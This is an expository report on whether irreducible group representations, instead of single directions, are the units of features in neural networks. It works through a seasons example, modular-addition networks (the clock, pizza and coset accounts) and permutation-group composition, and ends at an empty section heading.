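# Irreducible Group Representations as Units of Features in Neural Networks

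## Features as directions and features as irreducible representations

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its basic concept is the feature, a property of the input, such as the mention of a cat or of a particular month, that a network encodes in the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers disagree about the unit of this encoding. The prevailing view is that each concept has one direction in the space of those numbers. Others hold that when a task or its data has a symmetry, such as shifting every month of the calendar forward by one, the natural unit is an irreducible representation (irrep) of the symmetry group. An irrep is a subspace, often of two or more dimensions, that the symmetry maps to itself and that cannot be split into smaller subspaces that the symmetry also maps to themselves.

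### One direction per concept

A network processes its input in layers. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a typical layer as a map x ↦ σ(Wx + b), which multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each coordinate of the result. Each coordinate is a neuron, and the neurons' values on a given input are the activations. A layer with n neurons maps every input to a point in an n-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

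*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the directional view in a form that many later papers adopt. Each feature has a direction W₁, W₂ and so on, and an input whose features have strengths x₁, x₂, … has the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways; only the step from strengths to activations is linear. The standard example is word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) quotes an argument for linear encoding from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in a single step and could not do so if the encoding were nonlinear.

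Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" without committing to one, and noted that whether an encoding counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the term "linear representation hypothesis" has since come to cover a family of claims. Some of these claims allow features with several dimensions. The claim at issue here is the one-dimensional version, which gives each concept a single direction.

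Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, formalize features as directions by writing the activation of an input x as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are M directions and z(x) lists their strengths, at most K of them nonzero. M may far exceed the dimension of the space. They prove that this dictionary of directions is nearly determined if the inputs combine the features richly enough. In that case, no other dictionary describes every input with fewer than K directions at a time, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K of them for some input. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries,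 the largest of which had 131,072 entries.

That is good evidence that the directions are not artifacts of one dictionary size. It is weaker evidence that a direction is a complete unit, because this kind of sparse autoencoder can only return single directions. If the network's real unit were a plane, the autoencoder would return several directions inside the plane, and those could recur just as reliably.

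Some researchers treat features as multidimensional without appealing to symmetry. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it does not decompose into lower-dimensional features that are either independent or never occur together. This definition is statistical and shares only its name with irreducibility in group theory. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and uses a low-dimensional subspace in each as the unit of analysis. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that most concepts in the vision models it examined have more than one dimension. A feature can therefore have more than one dimension without being an irrep, so the symmetry account has to show that it picks out the right subspace, not only that one dimension is too few.

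The case for symmetry as the criterion predates these disputes. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, took from physics what they call Weyl's principle, that the elementary components of a system are the irreps of its symmetry group. Their running example is image rotation, which may change every pixel value but leaves the object in the picture the same. Because each new pixel value depends on many old ones, they argue that it makes no sense to treat a single pixel as a separate part of the picture. Their *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014) contrasts this idea with the usual statistical one, that the elementary parts of data are independent factors. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, later used symmetry transformations to define when a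 learned encoding separates the underlying factors of the world.

### Groups and representations

A group is a set of transformations that contains the composite of any two members, the inverse of each member, and the transformation that does nothing. Examples include the shifts of a calendar, the reorderings of five objects, and the rotations of a sphere. Calendar shifts commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but reorderings and three-dimensional rotations generally do not.

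A representation of a group assigns to each element g an invertible matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so composing two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In machine learning, "representation" instead means whatever internal encoding a network has learned. Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Piecewise Linear Representation Theory*, warn of this clash and keep to the mathematical sense. This report also uses the mathematical sense, except in the term "linear representation hypothesis", which uses the machine-learning one.

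A subspace is invariant if every matrix of the representation maps it to itself. An irrep is a representation whose only invariant subspaces are the zero subspace and the whole space. The character of a representation is the function that assigns to each group element the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace does not depend on the choice of basis, so a researcher can use characters to recognise an irrep inside a network without first finding the basis in which its matrices look simple.

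### The four seasons

The average temperatures of spring, summer, autumn and winter might be 9, 20, 11 and 4 degrees. These four numbers form a vector (a, b, c, d) in a four-dimensional space. Shifting each number forward by one season turns (a, b, c, d) into (d, a, b, c), so summer gets spring's number and spring gets winter's. This shift is linear, with matrix S. Four shifts restore the original vector, and the shifts by zero, one, two and three seasons form a group with matrices I, S, S² and S³. These matrices only reorder the coordinates, so they form a permutation representation. This is also the group's regular representation, in which the coordinates correspond to the group's elements, because exactly one of the four shifts takes spring to each season.

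S leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged and negates (1, −1, 1, −1), so the line through each vector is invariant. The vectors u = (1, 0, −1, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0, −1) span the remaining two dimensions. Since Su = v and Sv = −u, S sends any combination pu + qv to −qu + pv, which is the original vector rotated by a quarter turn within the same plane.

The shift maps the plane to itself but does not preserve any line within it. If it preserved the line through a nonzero point (p, q), the new coordinates (−q, p) would equal λ(p, q) for some real λ. Then −q = λp and p = λq, so p = −λ²p, which forces both p and q to be zero. The plane is therefore an irrep of dimension two.

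The list of temperatures (9, 20, 11, 4) equals 11 times (1, 1, 1, 1), minus (1, −1, 1, −1), minus u, plus 8v. Under repeated shifts, the 11 stays the same and the coefficient −1 of the alternating vector changes sign each time. The pair (p, q) runs through (−1, 8), (−8, −1), (1, −8) and (8, 1), always with the same length. After one shift, the 8 that measured the contrast between summer and winter becomes −8 in the coordinate for spring and autumn.

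| Subspace | Effect of a one-season shift | Character at shifts of 0, 1, 2, 3 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Line through (1, 1, 1, 1) | No change | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Line through (1, −1, 1, −1) | Change of sign | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Plane of u and v | Quarter turn | 2, 0, −2, 0 |
| Whole space | Every number moves on one season | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

The characters of the three irreps add up to the character of the whole space because the matrices are block diagonal in a basis adapted to the splitting.

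This splitting is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The vectors u and v are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, (1, −1, 1, −1) completes two, and (1, 1, 1, 1) completes none. Gibson and colleagues describe this splitting for a cycle of any length n. It always includes the constant line, it includes an alternating line if n is even, and each remaining frequency k contributes a plane that a single shift rotates by 2πk/n. Interpretability researchers call such a sine and cosine pair a Fourier feature.

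The shifts by zero and two seasons form a group by themselves, a subgroup of the full group. Composing both with a one-season shift gives the shifts by one and three. A subgroup shifted by one group element in this way is called a coset, and the cosets of a subgroup divide the group into equal parts. Here they pair spring with autumn and summer with winter. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has the value 1 on one pair and −1 on the other.

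Suppose a language model has one activation vector for each season's name. Each neuron then gives a list of four values, one per word, and the shifts act on that list as they did on the temperatures. If every neuron's list lies in the plane of u and v, the four activations have the form A, B, −A and −B for some vectors A and B, so spring lies opposite autumn and summer lies opposite winter. When A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the four points are the corners of a square, and each season is a quarter turn from the next.

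A defender of single directions can describe this square with two features, direction A for spring against autumn and direction B for summer against winter. The positions of four points cannot refute that description. The irrep account gives a reason to group A and B together, because the shift carries each direction into the other and so neither keeps its meaning. This reason depends on the symmetry. If the seasons don't form a cycle in either the model's training data or its task, the quarter turn is just a pattern that an observer has found in four points, and two separate directions work as well.

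### Splitting, copies and Schur's lemma

Every real representation of a finite group splits into irreps, as in the seasons example. A theorem of Weyl extends this to compact groups, such as the rotations of a circle or a sphere. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) uses this theorem in networks that predict physical systems.

The splitting is not always unique. If each season has a rainfall figure as well as a temperature, the space has eight dimensions and contains two copies of the plane. The two units could be the temperature plane and the rainfall plane, or they could be the plane in which both lists follow the same yearly wave and the plane in which they follow opposite waves. Infinitely many other divisions also respect the shift, but the four-dimensional sum of the copies is the same in all of them. The sum of all copies of one irrep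 is called its isotypic component, and its dimension is that of the irrep times the number of copies. *Sensing Theorems for Unsupervised Learning in Linear Inverse Problems* (2022) adapts a theorem from the mathematician Serre that the division of a space into isotypic components is unique. This complicates the theory of features, because a layer with thousands of neurons has room for many copies of the same irrep, and symmetry alone then determines the isotypic component but not the individual units within it.

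Symmetry also limits what a layer can do with these subspaces. A map f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in the group, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map between two irreps is either zero or invertible, so it must be zero if the irreps are not isomorphic.

The map (I + S)/2 replaces each season's number with the average of that number and the previous season's. It leaves the constant vector unchanged, sends the alternating vector to zero, and rotates the plane of u and v by 45 degrees while shrinking it by a factor of √2. It therefore maps each of the three subspaces into itself. An arbitrary linear map on four numbers has sixteen free coefficients, but an equivariant one has only four: a scale factor for each line, and a scale factor and an angle for the plane.

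Schur's lemma applies only to the linear part of a layer. Gibson and colleagues and *Graded Representation Theory of Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) both stress that nonlinear activation functions can connect different irreps.

Irreps and dictionaries of directions can be used together. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes keeping the sparse sum of feature vectors but letting the vectors transform predictably when a symmetry is applied to the input, while their strengths stay the same. A feature then has a direction for each input, and the group relates these directions to one another.

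### Why real and complex irreps differ in size

Over the complex numbers, the plane of the seasons splits into two lines, because the equation that had no solution above, p = −λ²p, now has the solutions λ = i and λ = −i. The shift multiplies the vector u − iv by i and the vector u + iv by −i, so it preserves the complex line through each. More generally, every complex irrep of a commutative group has dimension one.

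Activations are real numbers, so a network cannot use either complex line alone, only the real plane that the two make up together. For finite groups in general, a real irrep either stays irreducible over the complex numbers or splits into two complex irreps of half the dimension. The real irreps of the group of reorderings of five objects stay irreducible, as do those of the rotations of a sphere, while most of those of cyclic groups split. Papers on neural networks use both real and complex dimensions. For example, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) describes the irreps of the twelve-month cycle as one-dimensional, then converts them to real coordinates, where the months lie on circles in planes. An irrep that is one-dimensional in this complex sense does not support the view that a feature is one real direction.

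### Three claims

Evidence about irreps in networks can bear on three claims of very different strength. The weakest is the geometric claim that irreps describe how the activations are arranged. For the seasons, this would mean that the four points form the square with corners A, B, −A and −B, or a combination of that square with the constant and alternating patterns. A researcher can test this by measuring where the points lie.

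Symmetric data can produce such an arrangement with little or no contribution from a network. Cohen and Welling proved that if a data set consists of one pattern transformed by group elements drawn uniformly at random, then the coordinates adapted to the irreps are uncorrelated, and those within one irrep have equal variance. For example, finding the uncorrelated axes of randomly shifted copies of the list of temperatures recovers the plane of u and v without any neural network. Real data fit the assumption only roughly (photographs show more upright faces than upside-down ones), but the result is still a reason for caution in attributing such an arrangement to the network. Storan and colleagues therefore separate networks whose task is a group operation from models that learn from ordinary text whose statistics happen to be symmetric.

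The computational claim is that the network uses the irreps, meaning that later layers read these subspaces and the operations between them follow the group. A model could represent the seasons as a perfect square and still answer "what comes after spring?" from a table of four unrelated facts, without rotating the square. Levine similarly points out that a probe, a linear function that predicts a feature from activations, can succeed on a mere correlation. Showing that the network uses the irreps requires an intervention such as patching, which replaces some of the network's activations with those from another input and records how the output changes. For the seasons, one would rotate the plane by 90 degrees and check whether the model's answer moves on by one season.

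The strongest claim is the general one, that irreps are the units of all features. No number of confirmed cases establishes it directly. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes the same objection to the directional view, arguing that many examples of features that are directions lend little support to the thesis that all features are. Irreps face a further difficulty, because they are defined only relative to a group. If the group contains only the shifts by zero and two seasons, the plane of u and v is no longer irreducible, because a two-season shift reverses each vector and so leaves every line in the plane invariant. If the only symmetry is the transformation that does nothing, every line in activation space is an irrep, all of them are copies of one another, and the theory no longer favours any direction over any other. Cohen and Welling hold that Weyl's principle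 applies wherever there is a well-defined notion of equivalence, though they add that matters are much more complicated when the group does not act linearly. A suitable group is easy to name for the months of the year, but a defender of the general claim would first have to find one for a concept such as "cat".

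## Addition modulo a prime in small networks

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 equals 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a cyclic group under this operation, so a network that masters the task has learned a group operation. The task is simple enough to analyse almost completely, and it has become a standard test for interpretability methods.

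Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that predicts a + b mod 113. Its input is a sequence of three symbols, a, b and an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own slot and a 0 in the other 112, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4. An embedding matrix turns this vector into 128 coordinates. Four attention heads carry information between positions in the sequence, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result (a ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero). The network outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 candidate answers c. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

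### Adding angles

The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, giving it the coordinates cos wa and sin wa. It does the same for b. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line.

Attention and the neurons then multiply these coordinates and combine the products:

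cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The wraparound needs no separate step, because an angle that passes a full turn comes back to where it started. The last part of the network scores each candidate c by

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc.

For a fixed c, the values cos wc and sin wc are constants that the weights can store, so this step is linear. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

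The network needs several frequencies because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains. For example, on a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2, and there are only three distinct frequencies.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
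| 2 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.623, a difference of only 0.377. Each frequency arranges the seven numbers around its circle in a different order, so the highest-scoring wrong answers are different at the other two frequencies. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, a difference of 3.5.

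The −0.5 is exact. For a wrong candidate, the cosines at frequencies 0 to 6 are those of seven evenly spaced angles, so they sum to zero. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the other six sum to −1. These six form equal pairs (k and 7 − k), so taking one cosine from each pair gives a total of −0.5. By the same argument, the full set of frequencies gives a lead of p/2 for any odd prime p. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a simpler network that learns this full set, and the waves at these frequencies reinforce one another at the right answer.

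With 113 numbers, a single frequency puts the right answer's score about 0.0015 ahead of the best wrong answer's, and all 56 frequencies together put it 56.5 ahead. Nanda and colleagues' transformer relies on only five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give the right answer a lead of about 2.4 over the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it in either direction, modulo 113.

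### Each frequency is an irrep

Adding 1 to a rotates the point (cos wa, sin wa) by the angle w. Let R(a) be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by wa. Then R(a)R(b) = R(a+b), which is the defining property of a representation. Comparing the entries of the two sides gives the pair of trigonometric identities above, so the network multiplies representation matrices when it combines a and b.

The two-dimensional representation at each frequency k from 1 to 112 is irreducible. A rotation preserves a line in its plane only if it turns the plane by a multiple of 180 degrees, and k/113 of a full turn is never a multiple of 180 degrees. The frequencies k and 113 − k have the same cosine and opposite sines, so they describe the same plane turning in opposite directions. The 112 nonzero frequencies therefore give 56 two-dimensional irreps. Together with the constant line, these make up the regular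 representation, since 1 + 2 × 56 = 113. Memana (2026) uses the same classification in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*.

A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the score cos w(a+b−c) is half the character of the irrep, evaluated at a + b − c. A character takes its largest value at the identity, so the score is largest when a + b − c is zero modulo 113, which happens exactly when c is correct.

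### Evidence that the network uses these planes

Any 113 vectors can be written as a sum of Fourier components at these 56 frequencies plus a constant, so the informative result is how few frequencies the embedding uses. Nanda and colleagues found six sizeable frequencies in the embedding matrix, and only the five listed above mattered later in the network. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Projecting the neuron activations onto these directions gives approximately the functions cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), which explain 93% to 98% of the variance. Most neurons also specialise in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

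These measurements support the geometric claim. Nanda and colleagues tested the computational claim by changing parts of the network and recording its loss, a measure of error that is about 4.7 when the network guesses uniformly among 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
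| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not hurt performance. The network's performance therefore depends on these planes, and it improves slightly without the rest of the network's activity. This is very direct evidence for the computational claim, though only for one small network on one task.

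These ablations are weaker evidence that the unit is the plane rather than the line, because they removed or kept each sine together with its cosine. The task does give a reason to keep the pair together, since the cosine of wa is the same for 5 and 108, and a network with only the cosine direction could not tell these inputs apart. Someone who thinks the unit is a single direction can accept this and reply that the network has ten features, which it uses in pairs.

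### Grokking

The network answered all its training pairs correctly long before it got new ones right. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for most of the first 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its training pairs, and deleting the frequencies from its output made little difference. Over the next 8,000, deleting them worsened its performance more and more, although test accuracy had not yet changed. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised, and the test error suddenly dropped. The network was therefore using the planes well before its test error dropped. Without weight decay or another form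 of regularisation the network never generalised, and with enough training data it generalised without the delay.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also divides grokking into three stages driven by the competition between fitting the data and weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reproduces the delay in a simulation that keeps the training loss at exactly zero. Generalisation came after about 1,000 steps, as the embedding settled into circles of equal size in perpendicular planes.

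### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether all networks add angles in this way, a method they call the clock. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues trained a second transformer whose attention was fixed and uniform, so that it could only add the two embeddings. Both networks worked modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles.

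The network with uniform attention appeared to use the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. By a trigonometric identity, the midpoint equals

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, which gives the pizza algorithm its name. To determine which slice contains the midpoint, the network needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The resulting score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c), which is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

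That factor is a weakness because it can make different sums indistinguishable. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. On the seven-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for 5 + 2 the factor at frequency 1 is only 0.223. The circles at frequencies 2 and 3 make up for this, with factors of 0.901 and 0.623.

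To test for this pattern, Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. In the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. That network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses match under the pizza algorithm but generally not under the clock. Their average similarity was 99% in the uniform-attention network and 33% in the network with ordinary attention.

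As the strength of attention varied between the two designs, networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel. Others arranged their numbers on a line or on more complicated curves, so not every network trained on this task ends up with a few clean circles.

The clock and pizza algorithms start from the same planes, so the dispute is about the computation, not the geometric claim. The clock multiplies the irrep's matrices exactly, whereas the pizza produces the correct direction for the product but the wrong length.

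### Two attempts at a single account

Zhong and colleagues' result was a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same task arrive at similar solutions. Researchers at McGill University and elsewhere have since argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one mechanism.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The numbers with a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, so the paper introduces approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given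 frequency.

On the seven-hour clock, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. The numbers nearest to this answer are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1; 5, 2 and 6 at frequency 2; and 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Only 2 belongs to all three sets. A neuron can represent such a set by being active for its members and inactive otherwise, and the output layer finds the overlap by adding up the neurons' contributions. On this account, clocks and pizzas are different ways of building the neurons.

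McCracken and colleagues also explain why a handful of frequencies is enough. They prove that m randomly chosen frequencies put the right answer ahead of every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = ½, the bound is about 3.9, so four frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. The number required grows only with the logarithm of n. In clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention, trained on moduli of very different sizes, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of learned frequencies closely. The exception was a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learns all n/2 or so. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer brings the number down to a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

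McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to neurons in networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, a neuron's input before the ReLU was close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), a sum of one wave in a and one in b. Nanda and colleagues needed products of waves, perhaps partly because they fitted the activations after the ReLU, which turns a sum of waves into something that contains products. McCracken and colleagues also needed products in deeper layers of transformers.

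McCracken and colleagues' evidence for a link to the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem comes from n = 66, where every architecture favoured frequencies that share a factor with the modulus and so produce true cosets. But networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that share no factor with the modulus. The exact theorem would not work that way, which led them to the approximate version. This claim is looser and therefore harder to refute, since any neuron that follows a single wave is active on an approximate coset.

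In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (ICLR 2026), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied first-layer neurons in groups with the same frequency rather than singly. They treated each group's joint inputs as a cloud of 3,481 points, one for each pair of numbers modulo 59. The shape of this cloud depends on the phases φ and ψ. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, each neuron's input depends only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, so the cloud is a flat disc, as in the pizza, rather than a circle, as in the clock. If the phases are independent, all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb matter, and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions.

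They checked this on Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined, so the network labelled a clock also had a disc in its first layer. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, had a torus. For networks with up to three layers, they also counted the holes in each cloud, which distinguishes a disc (no loops) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two loops and an enclosed cavity). In 100 training runs per design, both kinds of transformer mostly began with a disc and moved towards a circle in later layers.

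Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. On a measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the side-by-side network. The small gap between the transformers is still statistically significant. They differed much more, by 0.78 on the same scale, on Zhong and colleagues' test comparing responses to a and b. Some first-layer neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained the product terms of a clock. In the companion abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the group says that both architectures have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products later on, which seems a fair description of the data. The ICLR paper's stronger claim that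 the clock does not occur naturally in practice holds only for a pure clock in the first layer.

*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists angle addition, the pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as separate algorithms. All three use the same two-dimensional irreps to build the same map, which takes two points on a circle to the point at the sum of their angles.

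### Addition without wraparound

One explanation for the circles is that addition of one-hot inputs is a convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into simple multiplication. There is some evidence that this is not the whole reason, because ordinary addition is also a convolution but does not seem to produce circles. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on modular and ordinary addition. The embeddings formed a circle for modular addition, but for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 they formed an evenly spaced line, with each number k at a point A + kB.

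The network's design made a line likely because it adds the two embeddings before any other processing. The easiest way to give 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 the same answer is then to make the two sums of embeddings equal, and enough such constraints force all the points onto a line. Networks with this design learned a circle for modular addition, so the design does not rule circles out, but a standard transformer might treat ordinary addition differently.

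If the result holds more widely, it limits the irrep account. Adding 1 moves every point on the line by the same vector B. In the coordinates (1, k), this is a linear map that sends (1, k) to (1, k+1). The map preserves only the line through (0, 1), so the plane is reducible but does not split into irreps. The theorems that guarantee such a split apply to finite and compact groups, and the integers under addition are neither. The network has learned a quantity along one direction here, which fits the directional view.

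*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the main training signal for modular addition consists of cyclic shifts, which the Fourier transform splits into separate frequencies. Without wraparound, a shift would push the last number off the end of the list, and the frequencies would no longer separate cleanly.

### Why this task cannot decide between the accounts

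Over the complex numbers, the plane of frequency k splits into two one-dimensional irreps, as the plane of the seasons did. The number a multiplies vectors in one by e^{iwa} and vectors in the other by e^{−iwa}. A 1 × 1 matrix equals its trace, so the matrix of such an irrep, its character and the Fourier wave of frequency k are all the same function.

Several explanations therefore make the same predictions. A network might have learned periodic functions because the task is periodic, or it might have learned the matrices of the group's irreps, or only their characters. In each case, the weights would contain a few sines and cosines. An explanation based on approximate cosets also predicts them, since these cosets are the sets where a cosine is high. The directional view predicts them too, with two real directions per frequency. The last layer uses ten functions, which Nanda and colleagues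 themselves describe as linear directions.

The task also can't show whether a network composes group elements in the right order, because a + b equals b + a. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) note that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and they looked for a description that would also fit other groups. We can only distinguish the explanations using a group with complex irreps of dimension two or more, where a matrix contains more information than its trace. Every such group is noncommutative.

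## Permutation groups: irreps or cosets

Swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order. Groups in which order matters are the real test of the irrep account. An irrep that assigns a single number to each permutation gives the products ab and ba the same number, because numbers multiply to the same result in either order. To tell the two products apart, a network needs at least one irrep with larger matrices.

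Two research groups analysed networks of the same design on this task and came to opposite conclusions, one in terms of irreps and the other in terms of cosets.

### Composition by multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extend the angle-adding algorithm for modular addition to any finite group. Given two elements a and b and an irrep ρ, the network would

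1. look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), and
3. score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹).

The matrix in step 3 equals ρ(abc⁻¹), which is the identity matrix when c is the right answer. The trace of a d × d matrix here is never more than d, and only the identity matrix reaches d. (Multiplying a group element by itself enough times gives the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix have absolute value 1, and d such numbers add up to d only if all of them are 1.) The right answer therefore gets the highest score, and no other candidate ties with it as long as ρ is faithful, meaning it assigns different matrices to different elements.

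As in modular addition, only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and step 3 is linear in the entries of ρ(ab).

The six permutations of three objects are the smallest example. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, every permutation is a symmetry of the triangle. The two permutations that move all three objects are rotations, and the three swaps are reflections. The 2 × 2 matrices of all six symmetries form the group's standard irrep. The identity has trace 2, each rotation has trace −1, and each reflection has trace 0.

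Let a swap the objects in places 1 and 2, let b swap those in places 2 and 3, and let ab mean b first and then a. With s = √3/2 and a semicolon between the rows, the matrices are

ρ(a) = [−½, s; s, ½]

ρ(b) = [1, 0; 0, −1]

ρ(a)ρ(b) = [−½, −s; s, −½]

The product ab is the rotation by 120 degrees, which sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The product ba is the rotation by 240 degrees. The group also has a sign irrep, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

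| Candidate c | Sign irrep | Standard irrep | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 120° (right answer) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Identity | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rotation by 240° | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the three swaps | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sign irrep cannot find the answer alone, because three candidates tie, but it widens the lead over the swaps from 2 to 4.

A network that uses this algorithm has to work with whole matrices until the last step, because the traces of a and b are not enough to find the answer. All swaps have trace 0, yet a times itself is the identity and a times b is a rotation.

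### Evidence from networks that compose permutations

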